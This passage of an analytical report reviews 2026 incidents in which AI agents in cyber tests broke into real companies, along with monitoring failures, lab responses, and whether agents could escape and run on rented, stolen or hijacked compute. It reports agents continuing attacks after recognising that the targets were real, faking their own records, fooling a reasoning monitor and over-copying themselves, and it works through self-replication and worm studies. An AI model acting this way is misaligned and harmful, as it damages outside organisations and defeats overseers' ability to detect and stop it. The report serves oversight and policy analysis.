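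That search missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven test runs, each with a single agent working for 10 to 34 hours, according to Anthropic's later assessment.

None of these agents had to break out of anything. Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left them connected to the internet by mistake, while the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access and that everything was a simulation. The models reacted differently when they found evidence that their targets were real:

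- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. It got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. It used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
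- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it realised that the target was real. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode, the model usually kept going.

Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, but changed its mind after more tests. When researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much the same. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. It found no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide what they had done.

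A Meta model hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). An Irregular spokesperson said it was the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed and that the model had not escaped a sandbox (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). Meta promised a full retrospective (Fortune, 2026). In September Google confirmed that its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

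Of the incidents described in detail, only OpenAI's involved agents that escaped by themselves and worked as a group, so it is the only one that provides much evidence about swarms. Anthropic's incidents are better evidence about supervision, because a single agent did real harm without needing to fool anyone. Neither company noticed an attack on an outside organisation while it was happening, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest of its four incidents.

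### Would monitoring have worked?

The main tool for watching agents is *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which another AI model reviews an agent's actions and written reasoning and flags anything suspicious. OpenAI already used it for many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not for the tests in this incident. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI says the system it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

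This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and made little effort to hide it from people. But OpenAI's estimate is probably optimistic, because the company had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, and no monitor will have that advantage against a new kind of misbehaviour. Somebody also has to act on an alert, and nobody acted on the one on 27 June.

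The agents also tried to fake their own records. They found a way to make it look as though they had run one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked results. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see, though it may be referring to different records from the ones the investigators read. Either way, a company needs to know which of its records an agent can change.

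When Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents, a new system that can block an action before it happens reliably caught the behaviour. But the monitors that review an agent's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's mistaken argument that it was in a simulation.

Scale makes false alarms harder to manage. The first stage of Anthropic's large search flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, which Claude then had to review. If a reviewer wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of those, people would have more than 900 false alarms to investigate. After enough false alarms, staff may start dismissing real ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false positives.

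### What the companies changed

By late August, OpenAI required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For models in the class of Astra, its next release, the rule also covered ordinary use with tools. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

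The 30-minute rule addresses the June failure by making stopping the default when people are unsure. On 19 July, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. OpenAI was also building tools to halt a whole type of test at once, and to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page. In October 2026, a METR review found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

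When an agent probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gets internet access, Anthropic's new system blocks it, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic also asked outside testers to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, to confirm that the task can be solved, and to tell the model which systems it may attack. These precautions take little effort, and checking the sandbox would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents.

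Both companies have also given outsiders longer access. METR's agreement to investigate the Claude incidents lasts eight weeks and can be extended, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving six METR employees broader access, much like that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

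OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators are more likely to find a weak rule than to catch an attack in progress. An evaluator with broad access in June might have asked why the monitors didn't cover hacking tests, or why an alert about cooperating agents hadn't reached senior staff. But the agents went from their first message to administrator access at Hugging Face in about three and a half days. A handful of outsiders can't watch tens of thousands of agents around the clock, so automated monitors and the company's own staff have to do it.

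### A few large operators or many small ones

Outsiders can supervise a few large operators more easily than many small ones, if the operators give them access. Placing six evaluators at each of the five frontier labs would take 30 people, while doing the same at 200 smaller companies would take 1,200, and few people have the skills. News also spreads quickly among a few companies that watch one another closely. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement, and Meta disclosed its incident less than two weeks after that.

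Large companies can also afford better supervision. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts and move about 150 product engineers to security and related work. A small company has far fewer transcripts to search, but it still needs someone who can respond to an alert at any hour.

However, concentration can turn one mistake into several incidents. Anthropic and Meta both relied on Irregular for testing, so its faulty setup exposed models from both labs. A small group of agents can also go unnoticed more easily in a large fleet, as happened at OpenAI.

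The biggest weakness is that outsiders still need the companies' permission to investigate. OpenAI decided which dates and questions the first investigation would cover. Because there are only five frontier labs, evaluators who fall out with one lose access to a large part of the industry, which gives each lab some influence over them. The law doesn't yet remove this dependence. European reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In the United States, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta calling for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose.

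The incidents don't show how large and small companies compare, because all of them come from large labs. Those labs have the most capable models, run the most demanding hacking tests and have the resources to search their records afterwards. If a small company's agent broke into someone's server in January, the company might still not know.

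## Whether agents could keep running outside the companies' data centres

Cutting off a lab's chips stops only the agents running on them. Agents could probably keep running elsewhere on rented or stolen chips, though in much smaller numbers and usually with weaker models. A botnet of ordinary malware could keep operating without any agents, at least until someone seized its control servers.

The possible arrangements need very different amounts of compute:

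| Arrangement | Compute it needs | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in a data centre direct ordinary malware on hijacked devices | A few AI chips, and only while the agents are giving orders | Whoever runs the chips can stop the agents; police and technology companies can seize the control servers |
| Agents run on rented or stolen accelerators | Roughly one H100e per agent for a frontier-sized model, all the time | The cloud provider, or the owner of the account or machine |
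| Small models run on the hijacked machines themselves | A powerful graphics chip in at least some of the machines | The owner of each machine |

### Agents that direct ordinary malware

Lee's argument that compute is a leash, which Sabin reported, assumes that a swarm has to keep paying for models and chips. Agents that build a botnet and then leave conventional software to run it don't have to keep paying, because they need chips only when they have something new to decide.

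An agent would need very little compute to run such a botnet. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* lists the number of attack commands from each of the four botnets disrupted in March 2026, which total more than 316,000. Some of the attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, a record. If an agent wrote 1,000 tokens to plan each command, the total would be 316 million tokens. At 35 tokens a second, one agent could write them in three and a half months, using about $5,000 of compute. Building the botnet would cost more if the agents had to find new flaws, but Mirai needed only a list of factory passwords.

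Botnets of this kind can be very large. In March 2025 Qrator Labs, a company that protects websites from floods of traffic, detected one with 1.33 million devices. A year later it had 13.5 million, according to the company's *Q1 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents statistics and overview* (2026). In November Google and its partners dismantled a botnet of 1.3 million Android TV boxes, and experts expected this to cut off access to more than 10 million other compromised systems. The boxes came with malware that rented out their owners' internet connections to strangers, according to Krebs's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). A swarm of agents could use such boxes to hide where its traffic came from, and the boxes would not need AI chips for this.

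A botnet's weak point is its controllers. In March the Justice Department seized internet domains and virtual servers, and in November Google took legal action against the domains and servers behind the TV boxes. Qrator Labs' *Q2 2026 DDoS, bad bots, and BGP incidents* (2026) reports that the largest botnet observed in the second quarter had 2.09 million devices, down from 13.5 million, and gives the March operation as one possible reason. If both sets of figures are right, the operation can't explain the whole drop, because the four botnets had only a little over 3 million devices between them.

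Cloudflare's *DDoS Threat Report 2026 Q3* (2026) also links the operation to a fall in attacks above one terabit per second, from 805 in the second quarter to 251 in the third. But the fall came months after the seizures, and Cloudflare blocked about three times as many network-layer attacks overall as a year earlier. The operation may have weakened the largest botnets without much effect on smaller ones.

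Qrator Labs found a botnet called Aeternum that takes its orders from a public blockchain, so police have no single server to seize. If agents ran such a botnet and a company shut them down, the botnet could no longer adapt or repair itself, but the malware would stay on the devices.

### Rented and stolen chips

Agents need accelerators to keep running outside a lab. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, puts the price of renting a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, at $1 to $2 an hour. One A100 can run a small but capable open-weight model. A larger model needs two H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour. The person using the chips need not be the one paying for them.

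Criminals already run AI models at other people's expense, which security researchers call *LLMjacking*. Sysdig, a cloud security company, traced hijacked compute and model access to an underground marketplace that resells both. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from August in which an attacker used a stolen cloud identity to run several AI models in several regions, which could leave the victim paying for every successful request. Sysdig sells protection against such theft, so it benefits if the threat looks large. Still, a resale market suggests that thieves have more access than they can use themselves.

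If someone steals an API key for a lab's model, the lab can cancel it. Stealing computing time on a server gives the thief more privacy, but the thief then has to supply a model, usually an open-weight one.

Stolen compute looks sufficient to run hundreds of agents, but tens of thousands would be hard to hide from the people paying for them. The critical population in Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, 463 agents, would cost about $22,000 a day. Divided among a hundred victims, that is $220 each, which a large company might overlook for some time. Ten thousand agents would cost $480,000 a day.

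Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that physical weapons can do only so much damage before they run out of fuel and ammunition, while software agents have no such limits. This describes ordinary malware well, but AI agents need chips much as weapons need fuel, and they stop when they run out. The argument is stronger if agents can capture new chips as fast as they lose old ones.

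### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

AISI used a benchmark called RepliBench to test the separate skills that copying would require: obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining compute, installing a copy and keeping that copy running. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. They were better at getting money and compute than at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine.

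A high score on separate tasks is weak evidence that an agent can complete them all in a row. If each of four stages had a 60% chance of success, and the chances were independent, an agent would complete all four about 13% of the time. The tasks were also simplified, and AISI concluded in that report that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence. They told an agent to break into a server, obtain login details, copy a model and its supporting software onto the server, and start the model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Models sometimes refused to take part, so the rate depends on whether refusals count as failures:

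| Model directing the attack | Working copies | Excluding refusals | Including refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 9 | 19% | 7% |

The higher rates are more relevant to a determined attacker, because rewording the request often got around a refusal, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model not to refuse. They are also rising fast, from 6% for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% for Opus 4.6 nine months later.

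The researchers had Claude and GPT install Qwen3.5-122B rather than copy themselves, because outside customers have no access to Claude's or GPT's parameters. A frontier agent that escaped this way would leave behind copies of a weaker model. To keep running at full capability, it would have to steal its own parameters from the lab and then find enough hardware to run them.

The Qwen models could copy themselves, and their copies could do the same. Starting from one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw each time. Air and colleagues then stopped the experiment. In a separate series of tests, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded 19% of the time on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

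Even a 6% success rate could be enough for the number of copies to grow if each copy can keep trying. A copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce a new one. A successful attempt takes 30 to 60 minutes, so if failures take as long, that is 8 to 17 hours of work. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. The copies could multiply faster than people removed them if the servers they targeted were as easy to break into as those in the experiment.

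Few real servers are that easy. Each target had one simple, planted flaw and no defences, and it stored login details that real web applications rarely expose. The researchers gave the agent the target's address. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find a server it could reach and break into, with enough GPU memory and disk space. Air and colleagues consider this search the most likely bottleneck, because only a small fraction of servers on the internet have suitable GPUs. O'Reilly, an expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, knew of nobody who had spread a language model this way in the wild.

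A model that can copy itself won't necessarily try to. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, put 21 models in charge of an online service and let them add copies of themselves to handle the load. Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 could both copy themselves every time, but Qwen created more copies than it needed in every trial, while Claude never did. More than half of the models strongly tended to make too many copies when the service was overloaded or faced shutdown.

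This is weak evidence about escape, because the models were allowed to add copies and stayed on machines they had been given. When AISI published its report, it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for clues about a scorer, not for somewhere else to run. But agents that would break into a company to pass a test might also break into one to get chips if they needed them for the task.

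### Models on the hijacked machines themselves

Most devices in today's botnets have far too little memory to host a frontier model. Kimi K3 is 2.8 times as large as Kimi K2.6, so it would take up about 1,400 gigabytes at the same precision. A cheap TV box has a few gigabytes of memory, and a home router often has less than one.

Dividing the model among many devices wouldn't help much. Suppose 1,400 TV boxes each held one gigabyte of Kimi K3 and passed their results along over home internet connections. If each handover took 20 milliseconds, the chain would need 28 seconds to write one token. An agent in a data centre writing 35 tokens a second is about 1,000 times as fast. Unplugging a single box would also break the chain.

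Small models need much less hardware. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, and Air and colleagues say it could also run on the best consumer graphics cards. A gaming computer or an engineer's workstation could therefore host an agent.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that a worm doesn't need a GPU in every machine it infects. Their experimental worm carried an open-weight model small enough to run on one GPU. When it captured a machine with a suitable GPU, it ran the model there. Copies on weaker machines sent queries to that machine and used the answers to attack further targets.

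The researchers released the agent 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 servers, office computers and smart devices. On average, it gained high-level access to 23 machines and copied itself to 20 of them. Fixing any one security flaw would not have stopped it. It also used published security advisories to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

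It spread very slowly for a worm, going from one machine to about 21 in a week. That means it doubled every day and a half on average, while SQL Slammer doubled in seconds. The average may understate its early speed, since it was running out of machines to infect by the end. A slow worm gives defenders time to act, but Guan and colleagues deliberately built theirs without any means of hiding, which a criminal would include.

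The researchers had also filled the network with common flaws. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls the experiment stronger evidence that a worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly. It notes that defenders can still stop the spread by isolating machines, cancelling stolen credentials, patching flaws and dividing networks into separate parts. The weaker machines depend on those with GPUs for planning, so they also lose that ability if a defender finds and disconnects the GPUs.

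Labs cannot control such a worm, because it does not use their models or chips. This makes it the clearest exception to Lee's leash. But an accident at a lab would lead to such a worm only if the lab's agents set up a weaker model as their successor or copied their own parameters out of the lab.

### How far open-weight models trail

Agents outside the labs will mostly use open-weight models, so the gap between open-weight and closed models limits what these agents can do. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its general capability index, up from around three months in October 2025. The difference in May was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

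Hacking is the more relevant skill here, and the gap is somewhat larger:

| Measure | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability (May 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks (July 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks (July 2026) | almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking (October 2026) | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a narrower gap than in 2025, when open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months. AISI gives less weight to the results for long attacks because they come from only a few simulated networks, but these results are probably still the better guide to what a swarm of agents could do without human help.

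NIST, the American standards agency, tested Kimi K3 on the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had taken over. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best two closed models did so in six and seven (NIST, 2026). A criminal can cheaply make more attempts. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

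Open-weight models are already capable of some valuable attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October test in which GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned the fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

If the lag stays at six to seven months, outsiders will get a model about as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol in early 2027. Such a model will probably need to run on a data centre server. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier. Agents that depend on hijacked personal computers would therefore be more than six to seven months behind.

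### Compute outside the two largest labs

A rising share for OpenAI and Anthropic might seem to leave fewer chips for anyone else. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two leading labs' compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples. Setting the world's total at 1 in the first year gives:

| Years from the start | Share of the two labs | World total | Everyone else's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
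| 0 | 20% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 27% | 3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 36% | 9 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 47% | 27 | 14.2 |
| 4 | 63% | 81 | 29.8 |
| 5 | 84% | 243 | 38.2 |

The share of compute outside the two labs falls from 80% to 16%, but the amount grows about 48-fold. If 16 million H100e were running at the start, that amount would grow from about 13 million to about 610 million.

This result depends on fast growth in the world's total compute. If the total only doubled each year and the labs' share rose just as much, everyone else's compute would grow about sixfold. It would end up smaller than it began only if the total grew by less than about 38% a year. Tripling each year is in line with recent growth. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world's chips can generate is growing three- to fourfold annually.

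Concentration makes the outside pool of compute about four-fifths smaller than it would have been. If the two labs had stayed at 20%, everyone else's compute would have grown 243-fold. The smaller pool might make chips scarcer and more expensive for criminals, but it wouldn't make them unavailable, since even 1.7 million agents, one of the highest thresholds in Crawley and Tanaka's example, would need only 0.3% of the outside compute after five years.

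Rogue agents couldn't use most of the outside compute. Much of it would belong to hyperscalers and other frontier labs, which have security teams and customers who want the chips. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply, so few machines are likely to be idle. But agents don't need much of this compute. A tenth of a per cent of it at the end of 2025 was about 13,000 H100e, enough to run more agents than OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. After five years, the same fraction would be about 610,000 H100e.
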